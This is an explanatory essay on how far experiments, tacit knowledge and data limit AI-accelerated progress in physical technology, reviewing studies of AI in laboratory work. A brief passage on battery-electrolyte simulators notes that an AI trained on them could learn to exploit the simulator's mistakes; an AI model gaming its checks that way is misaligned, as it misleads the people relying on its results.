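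Running experiments in parallel also saves time, but it usually takes more experiments. Suppose a process works best at one temperature and steadily worse on either side of it. An engineer who wants to narrow that temperature down to 1% of the possible range needs 11 tests if she can see each result before choosing the next. At two weeks per test, that takes 22 weeks. Running all the tests at once takes two weeks but requires 199 tests, while running them in two batches takes four weeks and requires 37. Two batches are therefore a good compromise here, but the number of parallel tests needed rises very quickly with the number of settings to adjust. With three interacting settings, a single batch on an equally fine grid would need nearly eight million tests.

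Computers can rule out some candidates before laboratory testing. EconoTimes' *Citrini Says Lab Costs Nearly Triple Computing in Claude Protein Test* (2026) describes a project in which Claude helped generate 318,484 protein designs, of which only 211 were tested in the laboratory, about one in 1,500. Testing those 211 still cost almost three times as much as the computing.

Experiments can also become smaller or faster. Heat takes about a hundredth of the time to spread through a layer that is a tenth as thick, so experiments on tiny samples often finish sooner. But a small sample may not behave like a large one. A thin enough coating, for example, dries without cracking, so it can't be used to study the cracks in a thick one. New methods can help more than smaller samples do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, suggests that AI might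 find ways to learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals. Researchers would first have to check such a method against animal experiments at the old speed, but after that every later project could use it.

Simulation could save the most time, because it could replace some experiments altogether. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argued that a million fast AIs could design a rocket quickly, but someone would still have to build and test it. One of his readers called physical tests a shortcut for people without enough computing power. Lee replied that nobody will ever simulate a launch atom by atom, so every simulation relies on simplifying assumptions that only a real test can check. A simulation could also be wrong because a supplier gave the wrong specifications for a part.

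The reader answered that engineers build skyscrapers without watching prototypes collapse. They can do this because they have already tested the steel and concrete and can use wide safety margins. A rocket has to be light, so its margins are thin, and combustion is hard to compute. New materials and drugs seem more like the rocket. The reader argued more convincingly that an AI would only need to make tests few enough and fast enough, not eliminate them.

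The best simulators also depend on past experiments. Duraisamy notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from data that probably took 100,000 PhD-years to collect, and that AI weather forecasts build on more than fifty years of simulators and sensor data. Amodei expects even very powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

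### Where matter sets the pace

All of these methods work least well when a process runs at a speed the researcher can't change and the researcher needs to know how it ends. A mouse takes about three weeks to develop before birth. Breeding more mice in parallel doesn't shorten that time, and neither do better choices, though they may reduce the number of generations needed. Biologists use yeast and fruit flies because they grow faster, but these often can't show what a drug will do to a mammal.

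Engineers can shorten some ageing tests by heating the material. A common rule of thumb is that materials age twice as fast for every ten degrees of added temperature, so a package stored forty degrees hotter goes through ten years of ageing in about seven and a half months. This works only if heat speeds up the same reactions that would occur at normal temperature. If the plastic softens or a new reaction starts, the test is misleading.

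Amodei thinks research on human ageing may most need a reliable biomarker, a measurement that changes early and predicts how a person will age. Researchers could then try a treatment and see within months whether it was working. But to find out whether a biomarker is reliable, they have to compare it with how long people live. Stored blood samples from old studies might quickly show whether it predicts natural ageing, but they can't show whether it still works when a new drug has changed it.

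Wear is similar. An engineer can test a valve that has to open once a month for thirty years by opening it 360 times in an afternoon, but that leaves out the corrosion between openings. She can simulate the corrosion if she understands it. Otherwise she has to wait for the valve to start corroding, and faster thinking doesn't help until then.

People partly choose how long to wait in such cases. Carmakers sell new models long before anyone has driven one for fifteen years, because they know enough about the parts to accept the remaining risk. People who wanted faster progress could accept more risk, at least where a failure would do little harm.

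### A century of progress in a decade

Amodei's essay examines what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He thinks people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence" for each task, because more intelligence may add little when something else is scarce, just as more pilots add little to an air force that is short of planes. He argues that the speed of the outside world, missing data, complexity, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics limit these returns. He expects these limits to hold progress back severely at first, and AI to find ways around many of them over time.

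He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. For this speed-up of about tenfold, Amdahl's law requires that experiments and other waiting shrink to at most a tenth of the time that whole projects take now.

Amodei's main evidence is the history of biology's tools. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which he takes as a sign that skill matters more than long searches. Many of the projects were small, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, he says biologists knew of CRISPR, which occurs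 naturally in bacteria, for 25 years before they realised it could edit genes.

That example is weaker than it looks, because biologists spent much of the 25 years finding out what CRISPR was. In the 1980s they had only noticed some odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, and no experiment showed that these were part of an immune system until 2007. More and better researchers might well have found this out sooner, but they would have needed laboratories.

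Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same hundredfold speed-up. He argues that experiments take a certain time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times, though many projects can run in parallel. If the longest chain of dependent steps takes five years, any number of such chains can finish within a decade when run in parallel, but none can finish within a year.

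He rightly points out that clinical trials, which sceptics often cite as the slowest step, are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect rises with the inverse square of its size, so a drug that is five times as effective needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If AI designs much better drugs, their trials could be smaller and quicker. But a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia would still have to last long enough for some patients to develop it.

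*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion by estimating research effort. In its model, which uses the same kind of equation as the work on the software loop, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. To allow for experiments and equipment, the essay rounds this up to 1,000 and multiplies by ten, giving 10,000-fold. Even in its conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and the software loop never takes off, AI research effort grows far more than this, by a factor of ten million in the ten years after it matches human research effort.

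The conclusion depends on the last step, multiplying by ten, which assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If half of research time goes to experiments, and these stay as numerous and as slow as they are now, research can go at most twice as fast, whether thinking grows ten-thousand-fold or ten-million-fold. The growth figures therefore add little to the case for physical technology, which depends on how far AI can improve, parallelise and simulate experiments. The essay gives plausible arguments about this but doesn't estimate how many rounds of experiments would remain.

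The essay also argues that slow fields can't hold back average progress across fields. Mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could together supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. That may be right for knowledge as a whole, but it has little bearing on takeoff in Cotra's sense, which counts only physical technology.

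In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that more research effort would produce more progress. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while by the measures they review progress stayed constant or slowed. Scientists can read only so many papers, so new ideas get lost, and universities reward people for publishing often. They argue that using AI to produce more papers is like adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam. They also worry about errors, because faulty use of machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before generative AI arrived.

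This is a serious warning about the next few years, but it applies less to fully automated science. AI systems can read every paper, and a company that wants a better battery doesn't care how often its researchers publish. The historical record also doesn't establish why progress slowed. If ideas get harder to find, a growing number of researchers will also produce roughly constant progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think harder-to-find ideas explain at most part of the slowdown within fields, because new fields keep opening up.

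In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they also argue that AI's transformative effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". Cotra and Narayanan discuss one reason in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A self-driving car has to drive in real traffic before it can learn from its failures there, so its developers must wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. AI products face this delay as much as new materials do. It would matter less for an AI that could learn from a few failures, or from failures in a good simulator.

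### Estimating one technology at a time

Most of these forecasts cover science as a whole, although the number and length of experiments vary enormously between technologies. In Epoch AI's newsletter in July 2026, JS Denain and Anson Ho proposed estimating these separately for each technology. Their views are not necessarily those of Epoch AI as a whole.

Their method starts with a precise description of a technology, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward. The next step is to state assumptions about AI, such as that each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on a single H100 chip. The assumptions might also cover how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control. The last step is to estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need, and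 to repeat the estimate with different assumptions.

Denain and Ho answer the objection that this work has already been done by arguing that most existing studies predict economic growth, and that an economy a hundred times larger might or might not include nanotechnology. Others cite fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, which shows only that something physical can grow that fast. The closest precedent is exploratory engineering, which looks for a detailed route to a future technology. For instance, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Such studies rarely include an estimate of how much AI would speed up the work.

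Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho suggest starting with a billion AIs that match the best human experts. If these could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Smarter AIs might still succeed where these failed, because they might need fewer experiments, but the failure would at least show which abilities the faster forecasts depend on.

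Denain and Ho answer the objection that the future is too uncertain by pointing to past successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communication satellites about 19 years before one existed. Denain and Ho admit that they picked these examples because the predictions turned out to be right. They add that their task is in some ways easier than forecasting, since it is more about finding a plausible route than predicting a date.

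That defence doesn't fit the proposal well, because the proposal's last step is to estimate how long the work would take. Tsiolkovsky could calculate which fuels would work, but not how many engines would explode on the test stand first. The completion date depends heavily on the number of failures. If a machine needs twenty successive prototypes and each takes three months to build and test, the work takes five years even if the thinking is instant. Cutting the prototypes to four would reduce that to one year. Engineers who have built similar machines could probably estimate the number of prototypes better than anyone can estimate the speed of science in general.

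## Whether reasoning can replace physical intuition

An engineer who has built many machines can often guess how many prototypes a new one will need, but she may not be able to explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. If people can only get such knowledge from practice, an AI can't get it by reading or thinking harder.

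Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist stays upright by steering towards the side she is falling to, and Polanyi worked out that, for a given tilt, the radius of the turn has to grow with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and telling it to a beginner doesn't help her. But a computer with a tilt sensor and a motor can apply it many times a second, and engineers have built riderless bicycles that balance by steering. So a machine may be able to use rules that people can't, if someone can find those rules.

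### The laser nobody could build from instructions

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that had a working laser, through a visit, a telephone call or someone who moved between them.

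Even a visit often wasn't enough, because the people with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a second laboratory found impossibly difficult. Yet a third laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

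Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that people who worked from a circuit diagram went wrong because they naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long. A longer wire has more inductance, which slows a surge of current, and the laser needed a very fast surge. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too.

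This is good evidence that the papers left out something essential, but weaker evidence that nobody could have written it down. Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A physicist can also calculate the inductance of a wire from its length and thickness, once it occurs to her that it might matter. An AI could calculate how much difference each detail missing from a diagram makes, and it might well have found the long wire that way. It would have had more trouble with the parts that nobody understood. One of the builders told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked.

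### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins (2001) defined tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on in person but cannot, or simply have not, put into formulae, diagrams and words. The difference between "cannot" and "have not" matters for AI, and Collins separated them in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* by describing three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we can't explain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, like the rules of a language. The economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010) illustrated the last two with Polanyi's example of riding a bicycle. Balancing takes somatic knowledge, but riding safely in traffic also takes collective knowledge, because every place has its own unspoken conventions.

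A machine might acquire each kind in several ways:

| Kind | Text | Video | Simulation | Sensors and robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational, such as where to put the capacitor | Only once someone has written it down | Shows things people don't think to mention | Can show which missing details matter, if the simulator includes them | Can rediscover it by trial and error |
| Somatic, such as handling a thin membrane | Very little | Shows the movements but not the forces | Gives unlimited practice, but soft and wet materials are hard to simulate | The most direct route |
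| Collective, such as which results a field trusts | What the group publishes, often late | Recorded meetings, if people allow it | Almost nothing | Little, unless the AI works alongside the group |

Relational knowledge is the easiest for AI to get. The long wire has been described in print for years, so a language model can now read about it. But as Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, published papers rarely mention which chemicals vary between suppliers, which published recipes need adjustments, or which materials several groups have tried and dropped. Like Polanyi, they think nobody can fully put this knowledge into words. One of their examples is more encouraging. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses, and the experiments it selected did better than those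 chosen by experienced chemists. In that case the missing knowledge was already recorded, and someone only had to collect the records.

Machines, like people, can have somatic knowledge without being able to explain it. When a neural network learns to handle an object by practising, the skill is stored in millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as instructions. Developers can still copy those weights to any number of identical robots, whereas every human apprentice has to start from the beginning. Polanyi's point was a much bigger problem for the programs of his time, which people had to write as explicit rules.

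Driving shows how predictions based on tacit knowledge can go wrong. Lowney (2026), in *Rise of the Machine*, recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers would never drive cars because nobody could turn the skill into explicit instructions. Collins also thought computers would never drive in traffic, but his reason was that traffic requires social knowledge. Both were wrong, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, though the taxis had to learn from enormous amounts of real-world driving.

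Collins still thinks that language models largely cannot acquire collective knowledge. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) return to a 2014 study in which Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists about a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. The paper looked professional, but the physicists decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised a familiar type of attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that experts learn to make such judgments mainly by talking to one another in small groups. Language models learn from what these groups later publish, so they are least reliable at the frontier of a field.

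The barrier is partly a lack of access to information. An AI can look up an author's record, and a company can let its AI read its researchers' messages and meeting transcripts. Collins and Thorne do expect machines to contribute to "hypernormal" sciences such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. If they are right, a laboratory science with settled methods could be easier for AI than a theoretical field in dispute. That fits poorly with the sceptical argument, which assumes that the extra difficulty begins with physical work.

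### The alien message and the falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks that a good enough reasoner would need very little experience of the world. He argued this in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story about a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars brighten and dim, one each second, and in a month and a half they transmit about four million bits, which form a grid. After years of work, the two leading theories are that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton, a simple rule for updating cells. Ten years later a second grid arrives and supports the first theory. The third grid forces a major correction, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect. The senders turn out to be rather stupid aliens running the universe as a simulation, and people eventually outwit them.

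The people in the story stand for an AI and the aliens for us. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

In principle, one photograph could contain more than enough evidence to pick out the basic laws of physics. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method of reasoning that would need infinite computing power. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^(−n). Each observation then multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation. A theory that takes 1,000 more bits to write than its rival starts out 2^1000 times less likely, but the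 two become equally likely after 1,000 bits of data if the theory predicts each bit with certainty and its rival gives each a probability of one half. Those laws of physics fit on a page, which holds far fewer bits than the millions in an uncompressed photograph.

But data can only help us choose between theories that predict different things. In a 2023 reply, the computational physicist who blogs as titotal showed that a falling apple does little to distinguish theories of gravity. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic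 error, but that doesn't affect the argument.)

The webcam can record only that both apples accelerate downwards at the same rate. That would also happen if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground pulled equally on everything. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so a reasoner who prefers simple theories has some reason to reject it. Henry Cavendish needed a specially built balance, a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure against draughts to measure the attraction between two objects. titotal had also tricked the readers by using computer graphics for the apple and the grass in the post's pictures, and the software that produced them contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

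titotal was attacking a stronger claim than Yudkowsky had made. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be on the AI's list, and a mathematician could put it there without seeing an apple at all. But a list of possible laws isn't much use until something eliminates the wrong ones. Yudkowsky's story actually illustrates this. Ten years of work by the best minds on Earth couldn't decide between the two theories of the grid, and then the first 128 bits of new data did.

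A much better reasoner could still learn much more from each observation. This is a good reason to expect AI to need fewer rounds of experiments, provided that somebody runs the ones that distinguish between the remaining theories.

### Knowing the laws and computing the consequences

A real AI wouldn't have to discover gravity, because it could read about it. But it would have to work out what the known laws imply for a particular battery or drug, which can take an enormous amount of computation.

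Most properties of materials follow from the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave. Storing an exact solution for N electrons on a grid with only ten points in each direction takes 10^(3N) numbers. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total, so their solution takes 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

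Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time of a common fast method grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and that of a more accurate method roughly as the fourth power. If both take an hour for a small system, a system with ten times as many electrons takes six weeks with the fast method and more than a year with the accurate one. The simplest versions of the fast method can get a semiconductor's band gap, which sets the colour of an LED, wrong by a factor of two. The accurate method is often still off by several percent.

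These calculations also assume a known and usually perfect crystal. A real batch contains impurities that depend on the supplier and on what was in the furnace before, and nobody can deduce them from the laws of physics.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes a limit on prediction that more computing power can't remove. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only ten days. Quantum uncertainty makes a perfect measurement impossible. Heninger and Johnson add that the average behaviour of a chaotic system is often still predictable.

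All this rules out an AI that simulates everything from first principles, but engineering rarely requires that. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that for many systems no mind can predict what will happen with less computation than the system itself performs. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* he adds that such systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", where shortcuts exist, and that brains and science depend on finding them. Engineers can also choose designs that fall within those pockets. For example, an engineer who can't predict the details of turbulent flow can still build a pump whose output hardly depends on them.

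The chemist who can see that a wet coating will crack is using a shortcut of this kind. She has watched a lot of coatings dry, so she can predict the crack without calculating how the molecules move. AI can learn shortcuts from examples too, as AlphaFold did for the shapes of proteins. So reasoning alone probably can't replace this part of physical intuition, but reasoning combined with enough data might. The obstacle is then a shortage of data, one of the four frictions that already apply to AI research.

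### Tacit knowledge in AI research

AI researchers also leave details out of their papers because they assume that readers know the usual tricks. As a result, a program written from the paper alone often fails to reproduce the results. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperRepro, an AI agent built to recover the missing details.

The agent first picks the most relevant cited papers with public code and decides which parts to reuse, adapt or write from scratch. Then it runs the resulting program, reads the error messages and training logs, and fixes the problems. Finally, it applies the recurring practices it recorded while reproducing groups of similar papers in a training stage. Li and colleagues link these steps to Collins's relational, somatic and collective knowledge.

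They tested the agent on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graph learning (machine learning on networks). They compared the performance of each reproduced program with that of the original authors' code, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the higher score. A program that didn't run counted as a 100% gap. PaperRepro's average gap was 10%, compared with 35% for the best earlier system and about 80% for a simple general-purpose agent using the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5. Li and colleagues also removed one component at a time:

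| Version of the agent | Average gap, recommendation | Average gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11% | 10% |
| No detailed comparison with cited papers' code | 22% | 25% |
| No lessons from similar papers | 37% | 39% |
| No selection of the most relevant papers | 44% | 48% |
| No running and repairing | 50% | 52% |

Collins's labels fit this study only loosely. "Somatic" knowledge here means whatever the agent can learn only by running code, which involves no body. Li and colleagues also define tacit knowledge as details that the agent can recover once it has all these resources, so their study couldn't have found tacit knowledge that the agent can't recover. Two programs can also get similar scores in different ways, although experts who read the code gave PaperRepro's an average of 8.5 out of 10 for qualities such as fidelity to the method, compared with 6.2 for the best earlier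 system.

The study does show that practice matters in AI research too, since preventing the system from running the code reduced performance the most. Collins's physicists also learned by trying, failing and looking at other people's working lasers. But PaperRepro could test each repair by running a program, and the public code available to it was like free access to every laboratory with a working laser.

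Judgement about what is worth doing may also be partly tacit in computer work. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict human verdicts on texts, such as whether a program's maintainers will accept a proposed change. Some models could use only criteria that a program could check or a person could put into words. Others also learned directly from the texts and verdicts, and they predicted better in every field. The gap was 8% to 26% in mathematics and 8% to 28% in software. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the whole gap is tacit knowledge, but the result suggests that AI can learn some judgements that people can't easily explain. The models had 2.8 million texts to learn from, though, and few laboratories have nearly that many records of experiments with experts' opinions of them.

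The need for physical intuition to predict how materials behave and judge what to try next looks like an obstacle that AI research already faces, made worse by scarcer data and slower feedback. The need for manual skill is an additional obstacle, because writing and running code doesn't require it.

### Whether skill carries over

AI may learn to do AI research before research in other fields, because it can practise on tasks that a computer can check quickly. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* expresses doubt that this skill would carry over to other fields. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out both sides of the dispute.

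Tom Davidson of Forethought expects an AI's ability to learn to carry over to physical tasks, even where particular skills don't. He argues that an AI that can quickly pick up law, computer games and drug prediction has probably found an efficient general way of learning. A small sample of real tasks might then be enough to check that it works in the physical world. Davidson points out that people already learn from far less data than AI does. For example, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's cars needed.

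That comparison is a bit unfair, because the teenager starts her first lesson with sixteen years or more of moving around and watching other things move. Her example shows that everyday physical experience helps a great deal in learning a new physical skill, but it doesn't show that experience with code would help.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. Other sceptics say today's models don't understand messy physical settings well enough to generate realistic training data, and can't improve without such data. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars, which had to learn in real traffic, took decades.

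One answer is to let AI practise in simulation, where developers vary the friction, weights and lighting at random so that a skill doesn't depend on the simulator getting any of them exactly right. Another is a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next from video or sensor data. A robot can use it to try out actions before making them. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple picking and placing for robot arms in laboratories where it had collected no data. This is a modest skill, but it suggests that plentiful video can reduce the need for robot data, which is harder to collect.

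Bisht and colleagues likewise recommend training AI scientists with simulations that check their answers. In their example, the search for better battery electrolytes, a simulation takes hours and only roughly indicates whether a material is stable, while making the material can take months. An AI trained this way could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes unless someone regularly checked the results against real samples.

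World models will probably help most with everyday objects, which appear in many videos. They will help less with a new electrolyte, because no one has made it before and no video shows its atoms. A battery company can still run its own tests, choosing those that would most improve the model, instead of waiting for customers to use its products. This works much less well in fields where failures appear only over years of ordinary use.

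Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks that gathering the missing data would lengthen a takeoff by several years. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he suspects that developers would first need months of recordings, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. That delay seems plausible for the chip technology loop. Reed also applies the argument to AI research itself, where people have to learn to design experiments and run huge computing clusters. The argument is less convincing there, because AI researchers already do most of their work on computers, which can record their code, experiments and messages.

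## Controlled tests of AI on laboratory and physical tasks

Most arguments about physical intuition rest on examples such as Collins's laser, but researchers have recently begun to run tests. The largest test measured whether language models could help beginners with hands-on laboratory work. Others measured how well AI chooses experiments and predicts physical behaviour by itself.

### Beginners at the bench

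In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks to learn basic bench skills, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive in a dish. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading language models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

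*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 four-hour sessions in which nobody taught the participants any techniques. Participants knew what they had to produce, but had to work out the method themselves and pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

Three of the five tasks counted towards the main result. Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the group with the internet alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 27% of the first group and 12% of the second to succeed.

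With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only 36% of the time.

The results for individual tasks are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. If the models had no effect, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. Among people who came to at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and the group with models also finished this task about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered the success rate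 somewhat or more than doubled it, but a very large benefit is unlikely.

Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful source, ahead of any single language model. Sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Over the eight weeks, the group with models came to see them as less helpful, while the group without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

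Biologists traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor, so Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find it hard. Yet more than half of the internet-only group learned it in eight weeks, with neither a teacher nor AI. Basic manual skills like this seem to require practice and an example to copy, but not necessarily an in-person teacher. The physicists Collins studied needed much more than that, though they were building a device that nobody fully understood.

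### Poor advice or unskilled hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that a lack of manual skill only partly explained why the beginners in the trial failed. They reviewed the notebooks and chat transcripts from one of the three core tasks, which began with choosing which materials to combine, a step done at a desk.

In the group with models, only 29 people made their last attempt with the right materials and a suitable method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded at the bench. The original analysis put the success rate at 21% because it counted all 56 people who had asked for the right materials, which made most of the failures seem to have happened at the bench. But many of the 56 had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. The 41% figure may be a little high, because people who chose their materials well may also have worked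 more carefully.

The models had often given wrong advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so the benefit could well be larger if the trial were repeated.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the same period and found a much larger benefit on work that needs no laboratory. In the study, 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, some of them about laboratory troubleshooting, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, although the experts had at most half an hour per question.

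The lower end of that interval is nearly equal to the upper end of the interval in the bench trial. But one study counted correct answers and the other counted completed tasks, so the difference doesn't show how much harder it is to work with one's hands. The language models alone also often did better than the novices using them, so people failed to get the full benefit even at a desk. This probably explains part of the weak result at the bench too. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with models never sent them a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped.

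Neither study tested AI as an experimenter or as a tool for helping experts with lab work. Those cases matter more for takeoff, because a company with an AI scientist would hire technicians who already know how to handle cells. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers calls for studies with experts, but expects them to be substantially harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

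Such trials are also slow. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models during the weeks it ran. The results therefore tend to describe models that are already out of date.

AI can also control machines directly instead of relying on human hands. DeepTech's 2026 article *AI科学家的最后一关* ("The AI scientist's last hurdle") describes a test in which language models used automated equipment to measure out a resin. Thick liquids flow slowly and cling to the equipment, so settings that suit water deliver the wrong amount. As the resin got thicker, the models' combined success rate fell from 86.9% to 32.9%. The same models ran whole series of experiments in real automated laboratories, where they did far worse than in simulation.

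### Reading results and choosing the next experiment

Researchers have to interpret the results of one experiment correctly before they can choose the next. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces BioBasicsBench, which tests this skill with 100 routine tasks. OpenAI built the tasks from real experiments with the enzyme-design company Ligo, and they include microscope images, plates of bacterial colonies and instrument readings.

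According to DeepTech, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. Some of Astra's mistakes were elementary. When counting colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. In another task, it told two patterns apart but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. OpenAI warns that the higher score doesn't make the model's judgement reliable enough for a laboratory.

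AI does worse at choosing what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) presents 20 tasks built from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. Each task stops at a point where the laboratory had to make a decision. An AI agent (a language model that can use tools) gets the records that existed at that point and must commit to a next step. The answer earns one point for each of about 20 yes-or-no criteria it meets, which are based on what the laboratory decided.

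GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at about 41% of the criteria, and three other agents scored between 18% and 30%. The agents did best at saying what a measurement was, where they met 47% of the criteria on average, but they met only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. Thirteen criteria concerned which experiment should come first, and no agent met any of them. Opus took a median of 35 minutes per task and Astra took 5, so extra thinking time doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself, although comparing two different models is weak evidence.

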